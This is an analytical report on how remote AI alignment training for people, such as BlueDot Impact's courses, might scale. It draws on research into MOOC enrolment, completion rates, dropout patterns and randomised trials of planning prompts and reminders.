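# What Online Education Research Implies for Scaling Alignment Training Remotely

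## Remote alignment courses and how they are meant to scale

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and of keeping those systems under human control as they grow more capable. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which covers law and public policy as well as machine learning. As late as 2020, newcomers had no obvious course to take and were usually advised to read through an online forum and ask researchers for their time. Since then, a few non-profit organisations have begun to teach the subject online, mostly for free. Alignment training here means training people, not AI models, and it ranges from two-hour introductions to months of supervised research.

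Organisations that offer remote alignment courses start from a shortage of people. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses in AI safety and biosecurity, estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety. It believes that number must grow fiftyfold, to 100,000, by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It argues that AI companies are racing one another, that governments struggle to hire people who understand the technology, and that no single safeguard will hold. It therefore wants treaty negotiators, model evaluators, security specialists and economists as well as alignment researchers. If one accepts the target, in-person teaching in one university town will not meet it, and remote teaching is the obvious candidate.

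### Four formats

Remote alignment training comes in several forms, and they differ most in how much of another person's time each learner uses.

In a self-paced course, the learner works alone, with no fixed group and few or no set dates. BlueDot Impact's *The Future of AI*, for example, is a free two-hour introduction that requires no technical background. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an October 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, announced a larger free course on Coursera, a commercial platform for online classes. The course abridges and updates *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, a research non-profit. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing AI. The course is a MOOC (massive open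 online course), which anyone may join and which involves little or no contact with a teacher. Once the material exists, each additional learner costs the provider almost nothing.

In a cohort course, a fixed group of people starts together and meets for discussions. BlueDot Impact's usual entry point is *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks). Each week for five weeks, a participant spends three hours reading and writing, then joins about eight others for a two-hour discussion on Zoom. BlueDot promises that an AI safety expert will lead the discussion, though in alignment courses generally the facilitator may be a volunteer who knows only somewhat more than the group. Applicants state when they are free, and BlueDot tries to match them with a group in a suitable time zone. A second BlueDot course, *Technical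 AI Safety*, follows the same pattern over six weeks, with two to three hours of reading before each discussion. BlueDot expects applicants to that course to know roughly how developers train language models.

Both courses also run as intensives, which cover the same five weeks of material in five days (six for the technical course) at five hours a day. BlueDot tells applicants that the two versions of *AGI Strategy* "end in the same place". The intensive requires a free week, but it leaves little time for work or illness to interrupt. The part-time version fits around a job, but it runs for five weeks, during which participants might drop out.

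In supervised research, by contrast, an experienced person guides each participant's own project. BlueDot's Project Sprint is a light version that takes 30 hours, includes weekly mentoring, and is for people who can already code. The full version is a fellowship that pays a stipend and lasts months. These programmes are small. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, counted a record 74 people in its full-time three-month fellowships in 2025.

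### From a failed course to a monthly one

Road to AI Safety Excellence, or RAISE, was an early, short-lived attempt to teach alignment online. Toon Alfrink, a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, ran it and could give it ten to fifteen hours a week. Its wiki entry, *Road to AI Safety Excellence*, described a field of only about 100 researchers that lacked talent more than anything else. Alfrink planned to address this with an online course that awarded diplomas. More than 80 volunteers signed up to write the material, but most did not turn up consistently, so he began to pay people instead. The project never had money for more than two months ahead, and he spent nearly all his time on overheads as a result. Moving to the EA Hotel, which housed people working on charitable projects, let the team grow to about four full-time workers and finish a first version. Then a large AI safety research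 organisation declined to renew its support, the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request, and RAISE closed in 2019 after about two years.

Accounts of the closure differ. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, attributed it to the team's attempt at a study, which "didn't show any significant improvement", whereas Alfrink pointed to the two refusals and his exhaustion. Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, replied to Leong with a more basic reason for doubt: the people building the course did not seem to have done alignment research, or to have the technical background they meant to teach. Alfrink also heard from an insider that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. That objection is relevant to any plan to train a hundred thousand people, and it is not resolved by the fact that other courses later succeeded in attracting students.

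The course that did grow came out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. Newcomers kept leaving because they could not follow the papers, and regular members kept explaining the same basic ideas. To address this, Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, arranged existing papers and essays into a seven-week curriculum. Ten organisers of local groups tried it between January and March 2021, in two groups of five. That summer Dewi Erwan, who ran the programme, opened a second round to applicants worldwide. He expected about 50 applications and received more than 250, some perhaps because so many people were at home under pandemic lockdowns. He accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

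Alfrink himself compared the two projects in November 2021. He attributed the difference to the Cambridge team's use of existing material, which let it concentrate on delivery, and not to money, time or senior staff. He was perplexed that nobody around him had thought of using existing material.

The programme took the name AI Safety Fundamentals, and its organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. The timeline in BlueDot's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. If the first three figures are yearly totals, they add up to 4,800, which fits the figure of about 5,000 that BlueDot gave in 2025 for all its courses. Other counts fit less well. A 2024 fundraising plan puts the number trained in 2023 at 800, not 900. *Who we are*, which sets out BlueDot's plans for 2024, reports more than 2,000 graduates since 2022, while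 the timeline suggests about 1,300 by the end of 2023. The *AGI Strategy* page puts the number of people trained at 12,000. BlueDot seems to use "participants", "trained" and "graduated" for the same totals, although a participant may not graduate.

In 2023 a BlueDot course took about five hours a week for two to three months, while *AGI Strategy* now takes 25 hours in all. A person trained in 2026 may therefore have put in half the hours of a person trained in 2023, or fewer, so the growth in enrolment overstates the growth in teaching. Even on the lowest set of figures, though, enrolment grew several times over in four years.

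Much of BlueDot's ability to run courses more often came from software. At the start of 2023, a staff member needed five to ten minutes to move one student to another group, and BlueDot launched a course every four or five months. By the end of that year, a tool handled the switching, and a team of the same size could launch a course every month. BlueDot expected its cost per student to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024.

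Discussion has been harder to scale because each group needs a facilitator. BlueDot began to hire Teaching Fellows on short contracts to lead five to ten groups each, and said in its 2024 plan that further growth would require more of them, working full-time. Ten thousand people in groups of eight make 1,250 groups. If a five-week course includes ten hours of discussion per group, facilitators would need to provide 12,500 hours, not counting preparation. At ten groups each, that would take 125 Teaching Fellows, or 12,500 for a million people.

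One way around this is to let local groups run the meetings. BlueDot estimated in its plans for 2024 that more than 100 local groups were already using its curricula. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Sᴛrategy course*, for example, takes ten to twelve people through BlueDot's readings on five Monday evenings in late 2026, in person and with its own facilitator. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run an eight-week reading group, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with experienced teaching assistants and no work outside the weekly meeting. Local groups find their own facilitators and rooms, but the teaching is uneven, and BlueDot complained that many used old versions of its material. Another provider, Lens Academy, replaces some of the human teaching time with AI tutors.

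### From sign-up to useful work

BlueDot describes its purpose as finding people, motivating and equipping them, and then connecting them to opportunities. Dividing this path into smaller steps makes growth easier to judge. A person hears of a course, signs up, is admitted (open courses skip this step), attends a first session and completes the course. Further training and finally a job in the field may follow. The example below uses invented numbers for one round of a cohort course.

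| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 1,000 | – |
| Win admission | 400 | 40% |
| Attend a first session | 320 | 80% |
| Complete the course | 240 | 75% |
| Enter further training | 60 | 25% |
| Start a job in the field | 24 | 40% |

Attrition is the loss of people between one stage and the next. Here, 80 of the 400 people admitted drop out before the first session, and another 80 drop out before the end. The 240 who finish are 24% of the 1,000 who signed up, 60% of those admitted and 75% of the 320 who came at least once, so a completion rate means little unless its author names the starting group.

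Now suppose that two of the 80 people who came once and then dropped out found jobs in the field. That is 2.5%, compared with 10% of those who finished. The course may not have caused this fourfold difference, since the people who finished may have had more free time, better preparation or a firmer plan to change career. A difference that comes from who joined or stayed, rather than from the course itself, is called a selection effect. Admission adds another, since a provider that picks the most promising applicants will have successful graduates even if it teaches them nothing.

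Measuring a course's effect requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without it. If 15 of the 24 people who found jobs would have found them anyway, the course accounts for nine. Nobody can observe this for any one person, so researchers randomly assign people to conditions when they can and compare the groups. BlueDot's advertised figure, that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, counts all graduates who found such roles, including any who would have found them without the course.

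If sign-ups in the example rose tenfold, to 10,000, a self-paced course could take them all immediately. A cohort course that admitted the same share would need 500 groups instead of 50, and ten times as many facilitators. If both courses expanded this way and people behaved as before, 2,400 would finish. They would then need places in research programmes, which the course provider does not control. The programmes open to outsiders mostly run once or twice a year with short application windows, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), and each place needs a supervisor. If there were still 60 places, the share of finishers entering further training would fall from 25% to 2.5%.

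The extra teaching may still be worthwhile. Sixty people chosen from 2,400 may be better than sixty chosen from 240. Some finishers will never need a fellowship because they can use what they learned in jobs they already have, such as at a ministry or an engineering firm. Others will found something new, and BlueDot has given out $12.6 million in grants to people who change career or start projects. But the extra thousands may finish less often or learn less than the first thousand, who sought the subject out when it was obscure. The value of a bigger intake depends on which of these stages grow with enrolment, which enrolment totals don't show.

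## Who enrols in open online courses, who finishes, and where they live

The most detailed records of how people progress through online courses come from the free courses that universities began to publish in 2012. That year Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded edX, a platform for open courses, and both have let researchers study click-by-click records of what learners did there. The subjects ranged from computer science to Chinese history and astronomy. The records are a close guide to what to expect from self-paced alignment courses, such as the Center for AI Safety's on Coursera, but a poorer guide to cohort courses.

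### Six years at Harvard and MIT

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers every open course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to May 2018. The 261 courses ran 565 times in all and drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. The founders of the large platforms had hoped to reach people with no access to a good university. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of Coursera, called this a "blue ocean strategy", in which the platforms would attract new students instead of competing for existing ones.

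In the average course, 52% of those who registered never opened the material. Among those who did, the pass rate rose from 5.0% in 2013–14 to 5.9% the next year, then fell every year to 3.1% in 2017–18, the last year in the data. The completion rate was far higher among people who paid for a certificate, but it did not improve over time either, moving between 44% and 56% and ending at 46%. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that six years of work on course design and research into learning had not raised completion.

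The overall decline may have more to do with certificates than with teaching. When *HarvardX and MITx* (Ho, Chuang and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the first two years of these courses, anyone who passed could still get a free certificate. By 2017–18, the number of certificates (about 20,900) was close to the number of people who had paid and passed (21,300), so free certificates had apparently almost disappeared. Among people who did not pay, the share who passed fell from 4.7% in 2013–14 to 1.0% in 2017–18. People who can't earn a certificate have less reason to take the final test, even if they study as much as before.

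Few people came back for another course. Of those who first joined in 2012–13, 38% registered again the following year. The largest intake, in 2015–16, had 1.1 million newcomers, and only 12% of them returned the next year. For the intake after that, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give 7% in their text and 10% in their table. Both figures leave out anyone who went on to another university's course, on edX or elsewhere, and the choice of such courses was growing. Still, an alignment provider that treats a short introduction as the first step towards a longer course shouldn't assume that most people will continue.

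Ho and colleagues found that across 11 repeated courses, participation fell by an average of 43% from the first run to the second. An exception was Harvard's introductory computer science course, which doubled in size, partly because the second run stayed open for twice as long. Enrolment held steady in the five courses that ran a third time. A provider that projects demand from its first intake may therefore overestimate it, although BlueDot Impact's enrolment has so far grown as it repeated its courses.

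Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente used these patterns to explain why, by October 2018, every major platform had begun to help universities sell online master's degrees, at prices such as $21,000 for a degree in accounting. They argued that if most learners leave and don't return, a platform survives by charging a smaller number of people who can afford to pay. Alignment courses mostly run on donations, so their providers are under less pressure to do the same. A completion rate of 3% is acceptable for them if the learners who finish are worth the cost of making the course and the rest take up nobody's time.

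### One course, several completion rates

MIT's first course on edX, *Circuits and Electronics*, attracted 154,763 registrations. *Interaction and Student Dropout in Massive Open Online Courses* (Harju, Leppänen and Virtanen, 2018) summarises DeBoer and colleagues' findings on what those people did. About 70% clicked on something in the course, half clicked on a lecture video, a fifth attempted a homework problem and about 5% finished. For the same teaching and the same number of finishers, the completion rate was therefore 5% of those who registered, 7% of those who opened the course, 10% of those who tried a lecture and 25% of those who tried the homework. DeBoer and colleagues showed that counting only students who met a fairly modest test of commitment could bring the rate close to 50%.

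Two more possible starting groups are the learners who intended to finish and those who paid. The table below uses these groups for all Harvard and MIT courses in 2017–18, based on counts that Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente published.

| Starting group | Size | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,717,333 | 30,650 | 1.8% |
| Opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| Opened it and said they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
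| Opened it and paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |

A person who joined two courses is counted twice. The first row includes only registrations with a known country, so the true rate is a little below 1.8%. The third row covers only people who answered a survey, some of whom also appear in the fourth row. People who paid made up less than 5% of those who opened a course but about 70% of those who completed one.

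A provider could honestly advertise any of the four rates, but the first row is the most useful for planning because publicity brings in registrations. At 1.8%, it would take about 5.6 million registrations to produce 100,000 finishers. That is nearly half of what two of the world's best-known universities attracted in six years, with hundreds of course runs on almost every subject. BlueDot's target is also 100,000 people working in the field, and someone who finishes an introductory course is at best a candidate for that work.

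Other courses have done better. Jordan (2015), in *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited*, collected public figures on 221 courses from many providers and found completion data for 129. The median completion rate was 12.6% of those enrolled, and rates ranged from 0.7% to 52.1%. Part of the difference is probably due to how she found the courses. More than a third of her information came from news articles and about a quarter from the social media accounts of instructors and students, and instructors have little reason to publicize low completion rates. Her data also included about ten definitions of completion. Most courses counted certificates, but others counted people who "kept up" with the whole course or took the final exam.

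Course length seems to matter too. Shorter courses in Jordan's data had higher completion rates, and 43 of the 221 came from Open2Study, where every course lasted four weeks. BlueDot's two-hour introduction is shorter than any course she studied, so one would expect a higher completion rate, though her data can't be used to estimate it. Completion rates also rose over time in her sample, while enrolment per course fell. She stopped collecting data in November 2013, before the decline at Harvard and MIT.

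### Who meant to finish

A course with a low completion rate may still have succeeded. Registration is free, and Ho and colleagues suspected that many people registered only to bookmark a course for later. Someone who watches two lectures on a topic they needed for work has learned what they wanted, but still counts as a non-completer. If most registrations are like these, the figures above reflect how few people firmly intended to finish, rather than the quality of the courses.

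Justin Reich tested this idea in 2014 by asking participants in nine Harvard courses what they planned to do, and 56% said they meant to earn a certificate. Jordan cites an average of 22% of that group earning one. Ho and colleagues, who include Reich, report 20%, compared with 4% of people who planned only to browse. When they repeated the survey across 35 Harvard and MIT courses, 57% of respondents intended to earn a certificate and 24% of these did, compared with 10% of the undecided, 7% of those who planned to do only some of the work and 6% of browsers.

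Respondents who planned to earn a certificate were three times as likely to earn one as other respondents, 8% of whom did. But three in four of those who planned to earn one did not. In Ho and colleagues' data, about 168,000 respondents earned no certificate, and about 87,000 of them, just over half, had said they wanted one.

Two-thirds of the people who enrolled did not answer the survey. Only 4% of them earned a certificate, compared with 17% of respondents, so they were probably less interested from the start. If the only non-respondents who wanted a certificate were those who earned one, people who tried and failed would make up only about 16% of all non-finishers. If non-respondents had the same plans as respondents, that share would be somewhat over half. The defence that many non-finishers never wanted a certificate therefore explains a large part of the headline figure, perhaps most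 of it. It does not explain why people who intended to do the whole course didn't finish, and they are the people an alignment provider most wants.

Other surveys give different numbers for that group, but none is high. The counts in Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente range from 12% to 18% over five years. They may be lower because they cover more courses and divide the years differently from the earlier report. Gardner and Brooks (2017), in *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs*, cite about 30% from a later Harvard and MIT report. Harju and colleagues describe a statistics course in which Lloyd Rieber surveyed 1,935 of 5,079 students. Of those who intended to complete the course, 35% did, compared with 19% of those who did not intend to. Harju and colleagues also report that in 14 Stanford courses surveyed by Kizilcec and Schneider, intending to earn a certificate did not correlate significantly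 with earning one.

Payment is a stronger predictor of completion. In 12 courses that offered an identity-checked certificate for $25 to $250, Ho and colleagues found that 59% of those who paid earned it, compared with 5% of those who did not. Most of this gap may be a selection effect. People who pay tend to be surer that they have the time and ability to finish, and some may wait to pay until they know they will pass. A provider that started charging could therefore have a high completion rate among payers but fewer finishers than before.

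### Degrees, incomes and countries

Most people who take open courses already have a degree. The best-known early evidence comes from *The MOOC Phenomenon* (Christensen, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013), which surveyed students in 24 University of Pennsylvania courses on Coursera. *Who Are They?* (Price, 2013) reports that more than 80% of the 34,779 respondents held a two- or four-year degree and 44% had some graduate education. The Cite (2013), a blog that summarised the survey, put the share with degrees at 80% among students from developing countries as well. However, the respondents were only 4.3% of everyone who had registered, as Ho and colleagues point out, and people who answer long surveys may be unusually well educated.

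Ho and colleagues had better data, because edX asked about education at sign-up and about 95% of people answered. They found that 69% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The median age was 28; 30% were women and 29% lived in the United States. In a Harvard Crimson (2015) article on a related study, Anant Agarwal, who then ran edX, acknowledged that two-thirds of those who enrolled were "highly educated". Dustin Tingley, a Harvard professor, suggested in the same article that the imbalance was partly due to the advanced level of the courses. If he is right, an introduction to AI for a general audience should attract a wider public than a course on circuits did.

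An audience of graduates is not obviously a problem for alignment training, because the field wants engineers, civil servants and economists, most of whom have degrees. Open courses also attract teachers. In a survey of 21 courses by Ho and colleagues, 39% of respondents had taught, and about a fifth of these taught the subject of the course. Only a fifth of participants answered, so the true share of teachers is probably lower. Completion rates don't measure how far these teachers spread the material. A teacher who never finishes a course may still pass its material on to a whole class, much as more than 100 local groups have done with BlueDot's curricula.

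Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, matched the addresses of 164,198 American participants in Harvard and MIT courses to census data on neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. On average, participants lived in neighbourhoods with a median household income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. For teenagers aged 13 to 17, the difference was $23,000. The odds of taking part rose by 27% with an extra $20,000 in neighbourhood income and by 69% with an extra year of schooling among the neighbours. Participants also tended to live in more densely populated areas, even though remote courses can reach isolated villages as easily as cities.

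Once people had enrolled, background made much less difference, at least among adults. Hansen and Reich found that the odds of earning a certificate differed by only 6% between neighbourhoods one standard deviation (about $30,000) apart in income. But teenagers with at least one parent who had a bachelor's degree had 1.75 times the odds of similar teenagers without such a parent. Ho and colleagues also found small differences among participants in general. Those with a degree earned certificates slightly more often than those without (by 0.8 percentage points, after adjustment for age, sex and country), and people over 30 did so more often than younger people (by 2.5 points). A provider concerned about the social background of its adult learners should therefore look first at who hears about the course and signs up.

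Most of the growth in registrations and certificates came from countries with a very high Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines health, education and living standards. In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's table, these countries supplied 62% of the growth in registrations from 2012–13 to the peak in 2015–16, close to their starting share, and 74% of the growth in certificates up to that count's peak in 2014–15. This supports a milder version of the claim most often taken from their paper, that growth came almost entirely from the world's richest countries. The platforms became neither more nor less global as they grew. The table in this section compares the first and last years, with certificate rates calculated from the published counts.

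| HDI of country | Share of registrations, 2012–13 | Share of registrations, 2017–18 | Certificates per 100 registrations, 2012–13 | Certificates per 100 registrations, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59% | 56% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| High | 16% | 18% | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 21% | 23% | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 4% | 3% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

In the first year, people in the poorest countries earned certificates more often than people in the richest, but five years later they earned them about a third as often. Ho and colleagues found a similar early pattern. Participants in the United States earned certificates slightly less often than those elsewhere, even among people of the same age, sex and education taking the same courses. The later decline in poor countries is more likely to have come from certificates starting to cost money than from learners losing ability or determination in five years.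 A fee that is minor in Boston can be several days' pay in a low-income country.

Price can't be the whole explanation, since a gap had begun to open by 2014–15, when most certificates were still free (the richest group earned 3.5 certificates per 100 registrations and the poorest 2.6). The first learners from poor countries, who accounted for only 12,600 registrations, may also have been more determined than those who came later. But these numbers are little evidence that people in poorer countries inevitably finish less often. They are also a reason for an alignment provider to keep its certificates free if it wants to reach officials and researchers outside the richest countries. Experiments that tried to narrow the gap between countries in other ways had mixed results.

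Coursera surveyed 780,000 people who had completed a course. Only 7% replied, and more than seven in ten of them reported career benefits, according to Campus Technology's *Coursera Survey Pins Down MOOC Benefits* (2015). Respondents from developing countries, particularly those who were poorer and less educated, seemed more likely to report benefits than others. The survey left out everyone who had dropped out. It suggests that open courses can be valuable to people far from a university, but it doesn't show how many such people they reach.

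### When people leave

Most students who drop out do so early. Jordan had weekly figures for 59 courses, most of them four weeks long. About half of those enrolled never started, many others left in the first two weeks, and then the numbers levelled off. By that point, almost everyone still opening the material was also handing in the assignments.

Dai, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding MOOC Stopout Patterns*, found a similar pattern in newer and much larger data, from 90 University of Pennsylvania courses on Coursera with 5.37 million enrolments between 2015 and 2025. For each graded test, they calculated the share of enrolled students who submitted that test and none after it. This share averaged 18.7% at the first test and 7.3% at the others. It fell by about 12% with each further test, but the share at the first test was far higher than this trend would predict, so they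 suspected that students left there for a different reason. They also cite reviews from 2024 and 2025 in which completion rates are still low, as they were in the early Harvard and MIT reports a decade before.

A recent University of London audit of its 16 most popular Coursera courses also found early dropout. Vladimirova's *Evidence-led course design* reports that in some of the business courses, up to 48.3% of learners left after the first few items.

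Smaller rises in dropout come at the breaks between parts of a course. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020), in *Going over the cliff*, took the idea from television, where viewers tend to stop watching at the end of an episode or a season. They followed 11,721 people through a Harvard astronomy course with 16 units in four chapters, and 18,925 through Harvard's introductory computer science course. After adjusting for the general decline in dropout and for differences in age, motivation and prior knowledge, they estimated that the odds of leaving at the start of a new chapter were about 1.9 times the odds elsewhere in both courses, though the coefficients in their table imply 1.4 for astronomy and 2.0 for computer science. In astronomy, the effect grew with each chapter. The researchers had expected the effect mainly among people studying for pleasure, and were surprised to find it just as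 strong in the computer science course, which teaches a marketable skill.

Two smaller studies had similar results. *Resource Usage Analysis from a Different Perspective on MOOC Dropout* (2017) examined four courses and found a small peak in dropouts at each change of week. Learners watched about 90% of the videos up to the point where they left and did almost nothing afterwards, so people who stop have usually been working normally until then. *Recommended Guidelines for Effective MOOCs based on a Multiple-Case Study* (2022) found that, across seven courses, the largest numbers of learners left at the very beginning and smaller numbers left at the ends of modules. Some others went through the whole course but did not complete the final activities.

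Alignment courses usually consist of weekly units on fairly separate topics. If the pattern carries over, the end of each week is a natural place to quit. Nobody will notice when someone leaves a self-paced course, but seven other participants and a facilitator will notice in a cohort course. Studies of live teaching and the alignment courses' own attendance records could show whether this keeps people from leaving.

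### Reasons, learning and design

A click record shows the last page a person opened, but not why they stopped. Gardner and Brooks note that some researchers therefore prefer "stopout" to "dropout", since they can observe only that activity stopped. When researchers ask, people mostly blame time. Harju and colleagues describe a survey after a 2008 course on learning theory, the first to be called a MOOC, in which 39 of 83 respondents chose lack of time and no other listed reason got more than three votes. Rieber's students who had meant to finish but hadn't also said that they had too little time, or that the course took more time than they had expected. In another survey, of 508 people, 69% blamed bad time management for their withdrawal.

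These answers deserve some caution, because lack of time is a polite reason to give and people who have left a course are the least likely to fill in its questionnaire. "I had no time" can also mean that the material was dull, or too hard to be worth an evening. The complaint that a course took longer than expected is more useful, because a provider can check it and correct the course description. Dense readings on machine learning may well take a newcomer longer than the two or three hours a week listed on the course page.

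A more hopeful explanation for the chapter-end pattern is that these people may have wanted one topic, learned it and left. Chen and colleagues point out that leaving after finishing a whole chapter is quite different from giving up halfway through a unit. But fatigue would produce the same pattern, and the records can't separate the two explanations.

Completion rates also don't show what people learned before they left. *HarvardX and MITx* (Mullaney, Waldo and Chuang, 2014) reports that in the first year of Harvard and MIT courses, 43,196 people earned a certificate and another 35,937 opened at least half of the material without earning one. Over four years, according to Harvard, the median certification rate among people who had opened at least half was 36%. Most of those who got that far therefore ended without a certificate, and some of them may know the subject as well as those who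 have one. Hardly anyone has checked whether they do. Of the 87 studies that Gardner and Brooks reviewed, 39 were attempts to predict dropout and 16 were attempts to predict certificates, while four looked at final exam grades, which don't cover leavers because they don't sit the exam. To find out whether people who leave after the second week understand AI risk any better, a provider would have to test them at the start and again when they leave, and most would never see the second test.

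Course designers who want people to stay can learn very little from three studies about how long a course should be. Jordan found lower completion in longer courses and recommended shorter, modular ones. Dai and colleagues found that courses with a longer expected duration lost fewer people at the first test, and suggested that lengthening a course might help. Both results could be true, since they measure different outcomes in different courses. An earlier study of 16 courses found no relationship between length and completion.

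Courses differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why students leave. In the data of Ho and colleagues, computer science courses had nearly four times as many participants as other courses, and only 7% of these participants earned certificates, compared with 14% in the humanities and 11% in government, health and social science. Computer science courses also set different kinds of work from history courses. Dai and colleagues find that courses lose more students when the first test has more questions, or more questions that need a numerical answer, but the cause could be the test or the subject. They acknowledge this and call for experiments. Jordan's finding that courses with peer grading had lower completion rates has the same weakness. Students may dislike waiting for one another's marks, or teachers may choose peer grading for courses that are already demanding.

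Even a deliberate change is weak evidence without a comparison group. After its audit, the University of London rewrote the openings of all 16 courses, adding a standard welcome, easier first tasks and early conversations with an AI coach. Vladimirova reports that completion improved, but gives no rates from before or after. Because no group of learners kept the old version, the improvement may have come from the new openings or from more motivated students that year.

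## Trials of reminders, plans, deadlines and deposits

Randomised trials are easy to run online because software can show one page to half the learners and another to the rest. People who drop out mostly blame a lack of time, so researchers began by helping learners plan. If a few questions on a sign-up form kept people in a course, an alignment provider could get some of the benefit of a facilitator at almost no cost.

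In an encouraging early trial, Michael Yeomans and Justin Reich used a pre-course survey to ask learners about their plans for doing the work. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), completion rose by as much as 29% among committed learners who were fluent in English. That is a relative gain, so a completion rate of 10% would become 12.9%. Similar prompts had already led more people to vote, save and get vaccinated, as Andor, Fels and colleagues note in *Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?* (2018). Unlike voting, though, a course requires repeated effort over many days.

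### Five exercises in 247 courses

In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) tested planning and related exercises on a far larger scale. The study ran from September 2016 to May 2019 in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with 269,169 students from nearly every country. After each student answered a few survey questions, the software randomly assigned them one of five short exercises or none.

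Some exercises asked students to write down when and how they would do the coursework. Another asked them to choose someone to hold them accountable for their progress. A third kind asked them to picture finishing the course, then what might get in the way, and to decide in advance how they would respond. In the value-relevance exercise, students picked values important to them and wrote about how completing the course reflected those values.

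The researchers registered their predictions in advance and expected medium to large effects. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that he had thought the study would take six to nine months and that they would "be heroes". It took two and a half years, and none of the five exercises significantly raised overall completion. The planning and accountability exercises increased activity in the first weeks, but the difference then faded. The early boost apparently only delayed dropout, although it might have been expected to help more people finish, since most who drop out leave early.

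Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that expanding such exercises from a few courses to many can cut their average effect by a factor of ten. A 29% gain would then shrink to about 3%, which would raise a 10% completion rate to 10.3%.

In the second year, they also used machine-learning algorithms and the first year's data to choose an exercise for each student, but this worked no better than giving exercises at random or giving none. Those algorithms date from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*, a 2026 review, still treats the trial as a landmark and suggests that such exercises may need targeting. It cites a 2023 study in which personalised reminders raised clicks on the material in one group of courses from 415 to 778. But activity also rose at first in the 2020 trial, and completion did not improve.

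### Learners in less developed countries

The value-relevance exercise was a partial exception. It came from a 2017 trial by René Kizilcec, Andrew Saltarelli, Reich and Geoffrey Cohen, who wanted to know why learners in less developed countries finished less often. Kizilcec noted that online learners from these countries tend to be well educated and highly motivated. According to MIT News, the team suspected "social identity threat", the worry that others will think less of you because of your group. A learner in Lagos who joins a Stanford course might take a hard first week as a sign that the course is not for people like her. Writing about her own values is meant to make that worry matter less.

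The trial had two groups of learners, one of 2,286 and one of 1,165. Stanford News' *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds* reports that completion in less developed countries rose from 17% to 41%. If that increase had held up, the intervention would have been among the cheapest ways to improve education.

In the 2020 trial, the exercise again helped learners in less developed countries in both years of the study. But the Harvard Gazette reports a gain of almost 3%, which probably means percentage points, compared with 24 points in 2017. The gain appeared only in courses where these learners were already finishing much less often than others. In some courses without such a gap, the exercise had the opposite effect.

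This condition fits the theory, since an exercise that relieves a worry can't help people who don't have it. But it is hard for providers to apply, because the algorithms could hardly predict which courses would have a gap. An alignment provider could check its own records for differences between countries and, if it found one, give the exercise to a random half of its next intake. It should not simply add the exercise to every sign-up form. Where the price of a certificate causes the gap, as it partly seems to have done at Harvard and MIT, an essay about values won't remove it.

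### Schedules, emails and dashboards

Andor and colleagues tested prompts during the course instead of before it, with 15,574 learners in four courses on two German platforms, openHPI and openSAP. Half saw a pop-up for scheduling their next session, and those who set a time got an email reminder shortly before it. The rest saw a pop-up with encouragement to keep up the good work. Of the learners with the scheduling prompt, 27.2% earned a certificate, compared with 27.7% of the others. The data are consistent with anything from a 7% fall to a 3% rise in the certificate rate.

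However, the prompt raised completion by 19% in the first course, which was also the smallest of the four, with 2,090 learners. Had the researchers stopped there, they would have reported a success, a conclusion they call "seriously misleading". They suggest that the result may have been luck, or that the prompt may have helped because that course sent few messages of its own. Prompts may also do harm, since making a plan can show people early on that they don't have the time.

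The exercise of picturing obstacles has had similar results. *Facilitating goal setting and planning to enhance online self-regulation of learning* reports that learners who did the exercise persisted longer in a controlled experiment with video lessons. The exercise made no significant difference in five real open courses.

One reason may be that many people write poor plans. *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?* analyses 650 plans from 15 open courses. Only a quarter of learners named a time of day, and those who did were more likely to finish. A provider could easily ask everyone for a time, but people who name one may simply be better organised, in which case asking the others would achieve little.

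A more basic problem with reminders is that people have to open them. *Signals of value drive engagement with multi-round information interventions* (Lasky-Fink and Rogers, 2022) studied weekly progress emails to 199,162 active learners on a large platform. Changing the subject line each week raised the share who opened the second and third emails by 1.1 percentage points, to about 41%. It had no reliable effect on what people did in the course, and the researchers had not expected to detect one. By the third week, more than 60% of these learners left the email unopened, although all of them had been active when the emails began. The platform also randomly assigned 234,621 learners to receive no emails. Comparing them with the learners who were sent emails could show whether such emails help at all, but Lasky-Fink and Rogers did not analyse that comparison.

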